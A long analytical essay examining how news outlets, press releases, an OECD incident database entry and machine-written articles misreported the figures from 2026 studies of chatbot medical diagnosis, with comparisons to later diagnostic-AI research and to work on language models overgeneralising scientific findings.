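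In the body of the article, Da Costa attributed the 95% and 35% to "a separate Nature Medicine study". But the list of key points near the top combined the two studies in the claim that ChatGPT and its competitors "drop from 90% lab accuracy to 35% real-world performance". The 90% is the claim about final diagnosis from the Boston study, and the 35% is the Oxford result for people using chatbots. No study measured a fall from one to the other, and the two studies used different cases and counted right answers differently.

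The same list gave chatbots "only 20% accuracy" with incomplete symptoms. Da Costa apparently subtracted the 80% failure rate from 100%, but accuracy includes partial credit and was around 75%, according to Peter Attia MD.

An article that correctly cites "35% accuracy" but gives no other detail could mean either of two results. Pulse reported that ChatGPT Health correctly identified non-urgent cases only 35% of the time, so it sent people who did not need a doctor to see one. The Oxford figure is about people who failed to find the right answer with a chatbot's help.

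Eickhoff's article for The Conversation also combined several studies, and its account of the differential diagnosis result was better than most. In the version published in The New Daily, Eickhoff wrote that the models failed "to suggest the right set of possible conditions" more than 80% of the time. Readers can tell from "the right set" that the answer was a list, and the phrase hints that the whole list had to be right. In the next sentence, however, Eickhoff wrote that accuracy "soared above 90 per cent" after the researchers supplied examination findings and laboratory results.

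This repeats the press release's error about the weaker models and adds another. The second question was different and easier, but "soared" suggests that the same models answered the same question again with more information.

Eickhoff made the mistake despite being an academic in the field who could read a scientific paper. The press release stated the claim plainly, and there was little reason to doubt it. The Conversation lets other outlets reprint its articles for free, so The New Daily ran the sentence unchanged, and a later correction to the original would not automatically have appeared there.

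Marcus discussed four studies in his post, including the audit, the diagnosis study and the Oxford experiment, and argued that results from different teams that point the same way are stronger than any one of them. That principle is sound, and the studies support his advice that people should not rely on a chatbot alone for medical decisions, but they do so for different reasons. In the audit, chatbots went along with misleading questions, while in the Oxford experiment, people got poor results from chatbots that do well by themselves. A chatbot can be right almost 95% of the time in one study and fail more than 80% of the time in another because the researchers asked for different things, so the percentages cannot be averaged or placed on one scale.

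The table traces the main figures to their sources.

| Report | Figure printed | What it measured | True source | Used correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker's Hospital Review | Final-diagnosis failures under 40%, as low as 9% | Range across the models | Rao and colleagues | Yes |
| Iraola Iribarren | Final-diagnosis success from about 60% to over 90% | The same range, as success rates | Rao and colleagues | Yes |
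| Tangermann | Failed 40% of the time on "more straightforward cases" | Upper limit of the failure rates at a later stage of the same cases | Rao and colleagues | No |
| ScienceUpFirst | Error-free references in 40% of cases | Median completeness score of the references | Tiller and colleagues | No |
| The Week | "50% error risk" | Unknown | Unknown, possibly Tiller and colleagues | No |
| CIDRAP | Poor answers half the time (49.6%) | Answers rated somewhat or highly problematic | Tiller and colleagues | Yes |
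| Marcus | Nearly half "highly problematic" | Answers rated somewhat or highly problematic | Tiller and colleagues | No, 19.6% were highly problematic |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | One in five wrong answers dangerous | Highly problematic share of all answers | Tiller and colleagues | No, it was two in five of the problematic answers |
| BMJ Group | 58% of Grok's answers highly problematic | Grok's answers rated somewhat or highly problematic | Tiller and colleagues | No, about 30% were highly problematic |
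| da Costa | 95% and 35% | Chatbots alone, and people using chatbots | Oxford experiment | Yes in the body, but misleading under the headline |
| da Costa | A drop from 90% to 35% | Final diagnosis by chatbots, and people using chatbots | Two unrelated studies | No |
| The New Daily | Accuracy "soared above 90 per cent" | Final diagnosis by the best models | Rao and colleagues, through the press release | No, it does not hold for all the models |
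| Rai | Above 90% for the best models | Final diagnosis by the best models | Rao and colleagues | Yes |

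## Late April and May 2026: from test result to consumer warning

Rao and colleagues wrote mainly for people who build medical AI or decide how hospitals use it. They concluded that language models "cannot yet be relied on for unsupervised patient-facing clinical decision-making". In its press release, Mass General Brigham called for close physician oversight and gave patients no advice. Within six weeks, journalists and commentators had turned the result into guidance for people who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms.

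### Futurism and the Washington Post

Tangermann turned the test result into a consumer warning in Futurism the week the study came out. The headline said that AI was giving millions of Americans "Horrendously Flawed Medical Advice". Neither of the article's two main sources had measured this. Tangermann connected the April study to the Gallup and West Health survey by imagining someone who asks about a rash or a sudden cough and gets dangerous advice.

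Near the end, Tangermann reported that one in ten survey respondents said AI had given them potentially unsafe advice, the survey's one figure on bad advice. That is far below 80%, but the true share could be higher because people cannot always tell when advice is unsafe.

The Washington Post article spread more widely, with reprints in the United States and Australia and a Spanish version in Argentina. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran it on 23 April. The article said that the models "got it wrong 80% of the time" but did not specify what "it" was. The previous sentence gives the example of telling a chatbot about a 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain and "asking what to do", so a reader would naturally think that the chatbots gave the wrong advice four times in five. The Financial Times headline had at least limited the claim to "early" cases. The Post article did add that the models performed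 well once they had more complete information.

It also described both the April study and the BMJ Open audit as "real-world tests, with humans posing open-ended questions". In the April study, software sent most of the questions, and they came from a medical manual. Calling this a real-world test hides the main reason a reader might doubt that the result applies at home.

The article usefully noted that the researchers in both studies had used general-purpose tools and that companies had since updated many of the models. Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai, who had no part in either study, called for independent testing and a public discussion about who should oversee it. Anthropic told the newspaper that its policy requires a qualified professional to review AI-assisted medical decisions, while OpenAI and Google declined to comment. Marc Succi and the audit's lead author, Nicholas Tiller, gave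 readers the mild advice to treat AI as a supplement to medical professionals and not as a replacement, which would be sensible even if the failure rate were 8% instead of 80%.

Editors and press officers then added their own mistakes. In the Australian reprint, Cha's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*, a photo caption says that 14% of those studied "would not see a physician". The 14% were recent users who reported skipping a visit, which doesn't mean they would refuse to see a doctor.

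On 21 April, George Washington University's press office sent reporters a tip sheet, *New Studies Raise Red Flags About Using AI Chatbots for Medical Advice* (2026), offering a professor of paediatrics and emergency medicine for interviews. The tip sheet repeats the Post article's mistake about how many of the audit's wrong answers were dangerous, so the press office probably worked from the article rather than the audit.

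### Gary Marcus's four studies

Marcus published his post on the day the Post article appeared, and in its title he asked readers not to trust a chatbot for medical advice. He was more careful than the newspaper in one respect, because he quoted the paper's conclusion about unsupervised use and left out the 80% figure. He also wrote that the researchers had tested the models on 29 questions, but they had used 29 cases, each with several questions.

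His argument depends on agreement between four studies in "four journals". Two of the studies appeared in Nature Medicine, so there were only three journals. His account of the Oxford experiment has more serious errors. He wrote that language models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, but that was the result for people using the models. He also wrote that the models did better when trained physicians used them, but no physician used a chatbot in the experiment. The better scores came from tests in which the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models.

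The difference matters because Marcus suggests that an expert could get more out of a chatbot by asking the right questions. That may be true, but Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study that gives it little support. In that study, doctors who used a language model did only slightly better on diagnosis problems than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

Marcus also mentions his friend Ben Riley, whose father, according to a New York Times article, was misled by AI about his leukaemia. One family's experience cannot show how often this happens, but unlike the four studies, it concerns a real patient.

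### Boston news and the authors' own advice

On 22 May the local news site Hoodline published *Boston Docs Put AI Chatbots To The Test* (2026), labelled "AI Assisted". It described the result better than the Post did, saying that the models had often failed to produce a "complete" differential diagnosis. It then quoted Succi, who had told NBC Boston that no chatbot, public or "medically specific", was "remotely as good as a physician". Like his similar claim to Medical Economics, this goes beyond his study, which also included no specialised medical models.

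Hoodline put Succi's remark alongside a list of dangers from the patient safety organisation ECRI. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* ranks the misuse of chatbots above a sudden loss of access to electronic records and above substandard or falsified medical products. ECRI published the list in January, almost three months before the study, so the ranking was not a response to the 80% figure. The list also does not support Succi's remark about medical chatbots. ECRI deliberately tested only common general chatbots and excluded health products such as ChatGPT Health, according to *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* from the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts.

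The advice became firmer as it passed from one organisation to the next. ECRI tells users to check what a chatbot says with "a knowledgeable source", which Hoodline changed to a clinician. Hoodline also wrote that the study's implications for users were "clear": save the conversation, note anything that seems missing and take the record to a doctor. These tips are reasonable, but they are not in the paper. The article also attributes to the paper the statement that chatbots are "not ready for unsupervised clinical-grade deployment", which is not in the paper either but comes from Succi in the press release. Readers would have thought all of this came from a peer-reviewed paper.

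Succi was more encouraging in *More People Are Turning to AI for Health Advice*, a guide from AARP, an American organisation for older people. He said the lesson for patients is "not to not use AI" but to avoid treating it as a doctor and to have a person check its answers. He recommended using chatbots to prepare questions before an appointment and to put medical jargon into plain English. He also advised users to mention their other illnesses and medicines, since a chatbot may otherwise answer as if they had none. He told them to assume that nothing they type is private.

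In the same guide he said he thinks the result applies to self-diagnosis because the models did worst at the stage when patients are most likely to consult them, just after noticing a symptom. In support, AARP cites a figure that 55% of people who use ChatGPT for health use it to check or explore symptoms. Succi had also warned in Healthcare Innovation that a patient might read an answer that is "confidently wrong". That danger is plausible, but he and his colleagues scored only whether answers matched the manual, not how confident they sounded.

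### What a test without patients can tell patients

A faulty list harms someone only if that person believes it, acts on it and ends up worse off than they would have been without it. The April study measured none of these steps. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about their symptoms and 80 get an incomplete list, which is the rate the study found for written cases. The study doesn't provide the other rates needed to estimate how many people are at risk. If a quarter of those lists leave out the person's actual illness, and a fifth of the people affected stay at home as a result, four people are at risk. If three-quarters of the lists leave it out and half the people affected stay at home, 30 are at risk.

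The warnings also don't compare chatbots with other sources of advice. Someone who doesn't ask a chatbot may search the web, ask a relative or do nothing, and any of those could be worse. A warning against chatbots assumes that the alternative is better, but the study had no comparison group and could not test this.

The models also could not ask for more information, such as whether the man with the swollen leg had recently been on a long flight, because the researchers gave them the manual's questions in a fixed order. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI was working with more than 250 physicians to improve its latest model, partly to make it more likely to ask follow-up questions. A chatbot that asks good questions might do better at home than it did in the test. Web search and the optional reasoning settings, which the researchers turned off, might help as well.

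Chatbots can perform very differently on questions that people really ask. A Pennsylvania State University study of real-world health queries found that about 76% of the answers were accurate, according to ICT&health's *AI chatbots still fall short as digital doctors* (2026). That leaves many wrong answers, but far fewer than a reader would expect after being told that chatbots get it wrong 80% of the time.

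There is still a good case for a warning. On 15 May, a family doctor pointed out in BMJ Future Health (2026) that patients may not mention all their relevant symptoms at the start and may add distracting details, because they don't know what is important. In the manual's cases, a doctor has already sorted the details and has usually examined the patient too. If models often fail to produce a full list from a well-organised history, they are unlikely to produce one from a patient's brief complaint, such as "my leg hurts".

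The argument is weaker than it looks, because a patient at home doesn't need the full list. The patient most needs the chatbot to mention the dangerous possibilities and say how soon to get help, and the failure rate doesn't measure whether it does either.

Rao and colleagues opposed unsupervised patient-facing use of chatbots, so the journalists who warned the public were following the paper's conclusion, though not its data. Journalists also don't have to wait for a count of injuries before warning people. Someone who can easily see a doctor can check a chatbot's answer with little effort, and missing a blood clot could be fatal.

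A warning to stay away from chatbots has a downside for people who cannot easily see a doctor. In Harvard Gazette's *Should you ask ChatGPT for medical advice* (2026), Adam Rodman, the Harvard physician who had recommended chatbots to NPR's listeners in March, called them a net good when people use them appropriately. The American Academy of Family Physicians also took a mixed view. Its *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* lists "brainstorming possible causes of symptoms" among the low-stakes tasks where chatbots can help.

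That is close to the definition of differential diagnosis, the task on which the models did worst in the April study. The two views can be reconciled, because an incomplete list of possible diagnoses can still give a patient a good question to ask the doctor, even though it is a poor reason to cancel the appointment.

### The Oxford experiment

Better evidence about the public had been available since 9 February, when Nature Medicine published the Oxford experiment. Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and asked them to treat medical scenarios as their own illness. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, and had agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider,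 and the researchers combined those lists into an answer key.

They then randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three used language models, one with OpenAI's GPT-4o, one with Meta's Llama 3 and one with Cohere's Command R+. The fourth, the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they based that choice on. Each group gave 600 responses.

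The Oxford test's marking standard was much easier to meet than the April study's, which required a model to name every plausible condition and nothing else. In the Oxford test, an answer was correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list, even if its other guesses were wrong. By this standard, the models working alone succeeded in 94.9% of cases. GPT-4o, which was in both studies, named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time in the Oxford test. If Mass General Brigham is right that every model failed more than 80% of the time in the April study, GPT-4o gave a fully correct list there in fewer than one in five attempts.

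People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The abstract describes this as no better than the control group, but the control group did significantly better, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. That puts the control group's success rate at no more than about 48% (34.5% means odds of about 0.53, and multiplying by 1.76 gives 0.93), so people without chatbots also got it wrong more often than not. Science News reports that their success rate was above 40%.

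Chatbot users chose the correct level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. The models alone were correct in only 56.3% of cases.

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations to see where the right answers had been lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Participants who named one in their final answer |
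|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

Some of the loss happened because the models did not get all the necessary information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only part of it. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

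The larger loss came afterwards, when a model had mentioned a relevant condition but the participant left it out of the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants named in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

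The advice also depended on how participants worded their symptoms. Two participants given the brain haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. According to Science News, GPT-4o correctly told the one who had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" to seek immediate help. The other described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. Sudden onset is an important warning sign of this kind of bleed, so the difference between the messages was medically relevant, but a doctor would have asked the second participant how the headache began.

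The study's main limitation is the age of its data, which the researchers collected between August and October 2024. OpenAI told Riddle that it had since corrected some of the problems in the older version of ChatGPT. Rebecca Payne, a family doctor and the study's lead medical practitioner, answers this objection in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*. She writes that studies of newer systems for triage, or deciding how urgently a patient needs care, suggest the same problems remain. If she means Mount Sinai's study of ChatGPT Health, it supports only part of her answer. According to AAFP, that study used 60 written scenarios, so it could show that a newer product still misjudges urgency, but not that people still struggle to get the right answer from it.

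The participants were also not ill. They worked from a script and received £2.25 each. A person in real pain might describe the symptoms better, or might be too frightened to describe them well.

### Which warnings the evidence supports

In the Oxford experiment, Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without people could predict how people would do. Exam questions on the same conditions were a poor guide, and so were conversations in which a second language model played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on each scenario had no relationship to those of real participants. The April study was also a test without people, so the Oxford experiment is evidence against using it to draw conclusions about users. The two studies therefore support each other less neatly than Marcus suggests.

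| Warning to the public | April study | Oxford experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's first list of possible causes may be incomplete | Supported, for written cases | Partly supported: about three in ten conversations included no relevant condition |
| A chatbot that does well in tests may not help you work out what is wrong | Not tested | Supported, for 2024 models |
| A chatbot may be no better than a web search for deciding where to get care | Not tested | Supported, for 2024 models |
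| Chatbots are worse than doctors | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chatbot advice injures people | Not tested | Not tested |

The Oxford researchers sometimes went further than this. Bean and colleagues wrote in a summary on their university's website that people are "better off not using chatbots". That is a fair conclusion about naming conditions, but chatbot users did about as well as everyone else at deciding where to seek care. In Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), Payne warned patients that asking a language model about their symptoms "can be dangerous". The headache conversation shows that it can be, but the experiment did not find it more dangerous than a web search, since participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the scenarios were.

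Others misreported the experiment in the same way as the April study, by treating a result for people as a result for chatbots. BMJ Future Health called 43% the rate of "correct advice" about what the patient should do next, but it is the share of participants' own choices that were correct. Its margin of error of two percentage points matches a sample of all 2,400 responses, so the 43% apparently includes the 600 from people who had not used a chatbot.

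## Up to December 2026: machine-written versions, a database entry and newer evidence

Some accounts of the study had no human author. The Machine Herald's *Mass General Brigham Study Finds 21 Frontier LLMs Fail Early Clinical Reasoning* (2026), published on 15 April, carries the byline of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model. It was more accurate than many human-written reports. Its headline applied the figure of more than 80% to "early clinical reasoning", which is broader than what the researchers measured, but the summary underneath named differential diagnosis as the weak point. The opening sentence kept the hospital system's phrase about appropriate differential diagnoses.

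The Machine Herald reported that the 21 models included the latest versions of Claude and other chatbots, but the byline also shows that this was wrong about Claude. The newest Claude model in the study, Claude 4.5 Opus, is older than the model that wrote the article. The study was already slightly out of date two days after publication.

### The OECD's "realized harm"

The OECD entry matters more because it is in a database of AI incidents that researchers and officials may use as evidence. The database separates incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. Its software classed the April study as an incident. The entry lists consumers as the people affected and physical injury as the harm.

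A short explanation, marked as AI-generated, gives the reasoning. It correctly identifies the chatbots as AI systems, then treats the study as showing that their use leads to many diagnostic errors, which "can cause harm" to patients by misguiding their treatment. The next sentence treats this possible harm as actual: "This constitutes direct harm to health". The explanation concludes that the study is an incident because of "realized harm".

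Both of the later steps are wrong. The study had no patients, so it could not have injured anyone. Even if the models had been diagnosing patients, a mistake that can cause harm has not necessarily done so.

"Hazard" would have been easier to defend, since an incomplete answer could plausibly lead someone to stay at home with a dangerous illness. But a product test is evidence about a risk, and is hardly a hazardous event itself. Engineers use crash tests to learn how a car might injure its passengers, and those tests are not counted in road casualty figures.

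The summary at the top of the entry is somewhat better than the classification. Unlike the title, it limits the figure of over 80% to cases in which the chatbots had incomplete patient information. Its claim that error rates "remained high" with full data is fair for the weakest models, which named the wrong final diagnosis almost 40% of the time, but not for the best, which did so about 9% of the time.

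The OECD states in a notice that nobody should report the monitor's information as the official view of the organisation or its member countries. It would therefore be wrong to write that the OECD had found that chatbots injure patients. The notice is less useful to someone counting incidents, because a search for physical injuries linked to chatbots could return this entry alongside cases in which someone was actually hurt, and the total would include both without distinguishing them.

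### A reversed result and an untraced one

AllMind, a site that sells AI-powered research to institutional investors, reversed the main finding. According to its summary, chatbots "produced the correct differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time", provided they had full clinical information. The site does not say whether a person or a machine wrote the summary.

The sentence seems to mix two results from the press release, the failure rate of over 80% for differential diagnosis and the success rate of over 90% for final diagnosis once the models had all the information. It takes the number and the task from the first result, and the success and the full information from the second. Each piece is in the release, which may be why the mistake is hard to notice. The next clause, that the models struggled early in the process, is correct and makes the whole sentence sound plausible.

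The error had little effect on AllMind's advice. It still concluded that human oversight was essential and described the news as cautionary. It predicted that hospitals would buy more software for patient intake and triage over the next two to four quarters, and that companies selling chatbots directly to consumers would face slower sales. It also claimed that the data reinforced demand for tools that save doctors' time. The study did not measure doctors' time, so that claim would be unsupported even if AllMind had reported the finding correctly.

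Another figure, 82%, appeared on the website Startup Fortune, which attributed it to a "Digital Health Safety Council". Rao and colleagues do not mention the council in their paper, and there is no confirmation that it or its report exists. The article's date is also unconfirmed, and if it was published before 13 April, it could not be a retelling of the study. Although 82% is close to "over 80%", that is not enough to connect the two figures.

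### How often language models overstate research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether language models regularly make findings sound broader than they are. Peters is a philosopher at Utrecht University, and Chin-Yee works in pathology and medicine at Western University in Canada. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Llama. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals, and 600 were summaries of full medical articles.

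The researchers looked for three changes between the original and the summary:

- A claim about a specific group or number of people became a claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A result in the past tense moved into the present. In one example, coffee "did not result in" more early heartbeats among participants, and in the summary it "does not" increase them.
- A description became a recommendation, so that a finding in favour of a diet turned into a statement that doctors should consider it.

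The researchers called a conclusion generalised if it had any of these features. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries had one when the researchers only asked for a summary, and when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Generalised conclusions after a simple request | After a request to avoid inaccuracies |
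|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely in every model in the table except Claude, and roughly doubled the odds of one across the models. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this with people trying not to think of a pink elephant, but did not test that explanation. Lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's wording is, reduced the odds by 76%. Most people who use a chatbot through its ordinary website cannot change that setting.

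Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The Claude models did best, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave generalised conclusions in 40% of its summaries of the medical abstracts, twice the share in the original abstracts, and this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the machine summaries of full articles with summaries written by people for NEJM Journal Watch, a service that reviews new research for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the machine summaries as in the human ones, which did not differ significantly from the original articles. But the human writers were experts writing for other experts, and the researchers acknowledge that press officers, who have more reason to promote a finding, might have done worse.

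The paper's abstract itself overstates the result by describing this odds ratio as "nearly five times more likely". Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 20% of the original abstracts have a generalised conclusion, the odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The researchers report odds about nine times as high for ChatGPT-4o, or 2.25, which corresponds to a chance of 2.25 / 3.25, or 69%. A generalised conclusion would therefore be about three and a half times as likely, not nine. The odds ratio for Llama 3.3 was 39, which cannot mean 39 times as likely in this example because 39 times 20% is 780%.

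Grawitch replied in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, part of a series on AI and human decision-making, that whether these changes are mistakes depends on what a summary is for. Someone who reads about a heart drug usually wants to know what it does, not only what it did for the people in one trial. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can be justified and useful. They compared the summaries with the original text and did not check whether the evidence supported the broader claims, so their percentages measure departures from the original, not false statements.

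A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025), compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such statements. Its example is "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which does not specify how many patients benefit or by how much. The three groups interpreted such claims differently, so a sentence that a scientist reads cautiously may mean something stronger to a newspaper reader or to a chatbot that summarises it.

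This research is a good reason to check a machine-written summary against the paper, but it explains only some of the errors in accounts of the April study. AllMind reversed a result, and the OECD entry claimed physical injury. Neither mistake is an overgeneralisation, so a summary could contain either one and still pass the test for all three changes.

The test would also have trouble with the April paper because its abstract already generalises. Rao and colleagues wrote that current language models "remain limited in early diagnostic reasoning" and that people cannot yet rely on them for unsupervised decisions with patients. Those are present-tense claims about a whole category of product, and they include a recommendation, so a machine that repeated them would count as faithful.

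Human writers made the same kinds of changes. The Financial Times headline used "misdiagnose" and described a 2025 test in the present tense. The machine-written texts came later and may have relied on the news coverage. The OECD monitor attaches news articles to its entries, so its software probably classified the reporting of the study rather than the paper. If so, the word "misdiagnose" would have made an injury seem more likely than "failed to produce a complete list" would have.

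### Corrections and letters

As of early December 2026, there was no known correction to the paper, letter to the journal, reply from the researchers or fact-check of the coverage. One could exist, because short notices and online comments are easy to miss.

The journal could correct the paper's inconsistency about which model was weakest, and Mass General Brigham could correct the 90% claim in its press release. Neither could correct "misdiagnose", which came from the Financial Times headline. Only the Financial Times could have changed that headline, and the many outlets that repeated the claim would each have had to make their own correction.

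A letter to the journal might have been more useful than a correction. Its writer could have asked how often the models' lists left out the patient's actual illness, how often they left out a dangerous one, and how many lists failed only because they included an extra condition. The researchers marked every answer against the manual's options, so they probably have the data to answer all three.

### A test on real emergency cases

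On 30 April, 17 days after the study came out, the journal Science published research that led to almost the opposite headline. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reported on experiments by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston teaching hospital outside the Mass General Brigham system. The researchers tested an OpenAI reasoning model. One experiment used the records of patients the hospital's emergency department had already treated.

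According to Michigan Public, the team graded the model's diagnosis at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission to the hospital. The first, triage, is the most relevant here because the least information is available then. At triage, the model's diagnosis was exactly right or very close in 51 of the 76 cases (67.1%), compared with 42 (55.3%) for doctors.

The model belonged to OpenAI's o1 series, and two versions from that series were among the 21 models in the April study. Models from one series could therefore do badly at listing every plausible condition in a written case and still do better than doctors at naming a real patient's illness soon after arrival. This is possible because a list that leaves out one condition may still have the right answer at the top.

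The experiment also included a comparison with doctors, which was missing in April. The doctors missed the diagnosis at triage in almost half of the cases, which suggests that early diagnosis is hard for doctors as well as chatbots. However, the model outperformed the doctors by only nine cases. It worked from text, without seeing the patients or their scans, and the cases were in the past, so its answers didn't affect anyone's treatment.

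Crediting both studies only to "Harvard" would suggest that, in the same month, Harvard reported both that chatbots misdiagnose 80% of cases and that AI diagnoses better than doctors.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In the April study, the models received the test results whether or not they had requested the right tests. Microsoft's researchers did not give that help to their system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which begins with limited information and has to choose what to ask the patient and which tests to order. In *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, a Reuters report on the paper that Science published on 22 October, Lapid (2026) explains that the "orchestrator" simulates a panel of clinical experts to organise the work. The system updates its working hypotheses as each result arrives.

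The main test used 304 complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results for these and for a second set of more typical emergency cases.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cases, doctors with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
| Complex cases, doctors without references | 83% | 22% |
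| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The row with references exists because of a fair criticism of an earlier version of the research, which Microsoft released in 2025. In that version, Microsoft's system was 85.5% accurate and 21 experienced physicians were 20% accurate. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians had worked without textbooks or colleagues, which few doctors do when a case baffles them. The system was more than four times as accurate as the doctors in the 2025 figures, and 2.3 times as accurate as doctors with references in 2026.

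Part of the criticism still applies. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists. The journal's cases are unusual and confusing by design, and a general physician would normally refer such a patient. On the emergency cases, which are closer to ordinary work, the doctors did better and the system's lead was smaller, though still large.

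The 2025 version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, also shows how much of the performance came from the underlying model. OpenAI's o3, an ordinary reasoning model, chose its own questions and tests without the orchestrator and reached 78.6% accuracy at an estimated $7,850 in tests per case. With the orchestrator, the system scored 79.9% for $2,397 or 85.5% for $7,184. The orchestrator therefore cut the cost of tests by more than two-thirds at about the same accuracy, or added about seven percentage points at about the same cost.

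This bears on two arguments from April. Marc Succi had worried that a chatbot might reach the right answer only by ordering too many tests. Microsoft measured the cost of the tests, and Lapid reports that it was lower when the orchestrator planned the investigation than when doctors did. The result also casts some doubt on the April paper's claim that language models settle on one answer too early. A model that regularly did so would stop investigating too soon and would be unlikely to solve so many difficult cases. But neither point is conclusive, because the costs are estimates from a simulation and Microsoft designed the orchestrator to keep the system investigating.

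The 83% also cannot be compared with April's 80%, so the two headlines together do not show that AI went from 80% wrong to 83% right in six months. Microsoft scored whether its system reached the expected diagnosis. The closest match in the April study is the final diagnosis questions, which the best models answered correctly about 91% of the time when given all the findings. Microsoft's figure does not show whether its system would produce a complete differential.

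Journalists reported the limits of this study better than those of the April one. Fox News included the word "simulated" in its headline, *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), which was enough to show readers that no patients were involved. The article also explained early on that the doctors were not specialists working together. EconoTimes told readers that the research did not establish patient outcomes.

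### Everyday questions and changing one's mind

The Pennsylvania State University study of health questions, which ICT&health reported on 31 May, is newer than the April study but did not test newer models. Participants used ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were also among the older models in the April study.

The researchers held a "Diagnose-a-thon" in which 34 staff, faculty members and students submitted 212 questions. Nine board-certified physicians rated 76.2% of the answers as accurate, which leaves about 50 inaccurate answers if each question received one answer. The sample size gives a margin of error of about six percentage points, but the true uncertainty is larger because each person submitted about six questions on average. Some questions were hypothetical, and some took a doctor's point of view, so they only approximate what patients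 ask at home.

According to ICT&health, the answers were better in obstetrics and gynaecology than in internal medicine, neurology and dermatology. Questions of 60 to 250 characters tended to get more accurate answers than very short or very detailed ones. When the researchers gave the models medical textbooks and guidelines to draw on, reviewers did not consistently prefer the new answers, and for Gemini and Llama they preferred the original ones. This is a reason to doubt that the models in the April study would have done much better with access to medical references, though the Penn State team tested older models on different questions.

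The report also puts the error rate at roughly twice that of physicians. No physicians answered the study's 212 questions, so the physician rate is an estimate from elsewhere, and it may be based on a different way of counting errors.

The same article describes an earlier study that supports the April researchers' concern more directly than their own data do. In 2025, a team led by Liam McCoy gave ten leading models script concordance tests, which medical schools use to assess judgement under uncertainty. Test-takers read a possible diagnosis and a new piece of information, then judge how much the information should change a doctor's opinion. ICT&health reports that the models often misjudged uncertainty, gave too much weight to irrelevant details and failed to revise their conclusions. They performed about as well as junior medical students, and worse than senior residents and experienced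 physicians.

McCoy's team therefore measured directly how models revise their opinions and compared them with humans, while the April study did neither. For journalists who wanted evidence that chatbots reason poorly when a case is uncertain, these results were a better choice than the 80% figure. The models McCoy's team tested are also at least a year old.

### The 80% figure and newer models

Rao and colleagues finished their analyses in December 2025. The companies have since replaced the newest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The paper refers to "current" models, and the headlines are in the present tense. Because AI products change within months, someone who finds either in December 2026 could easily mistake a past result for a description of the chatbot on their phone.

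There is no known rerun of the April test on current models. One would not be hard to organise, because Rao and colleagues write that they intend their framework for testing newer models and systems with added tools, and the manual's cases and answers are online. But newer models are more likely to have been trained on those cases.

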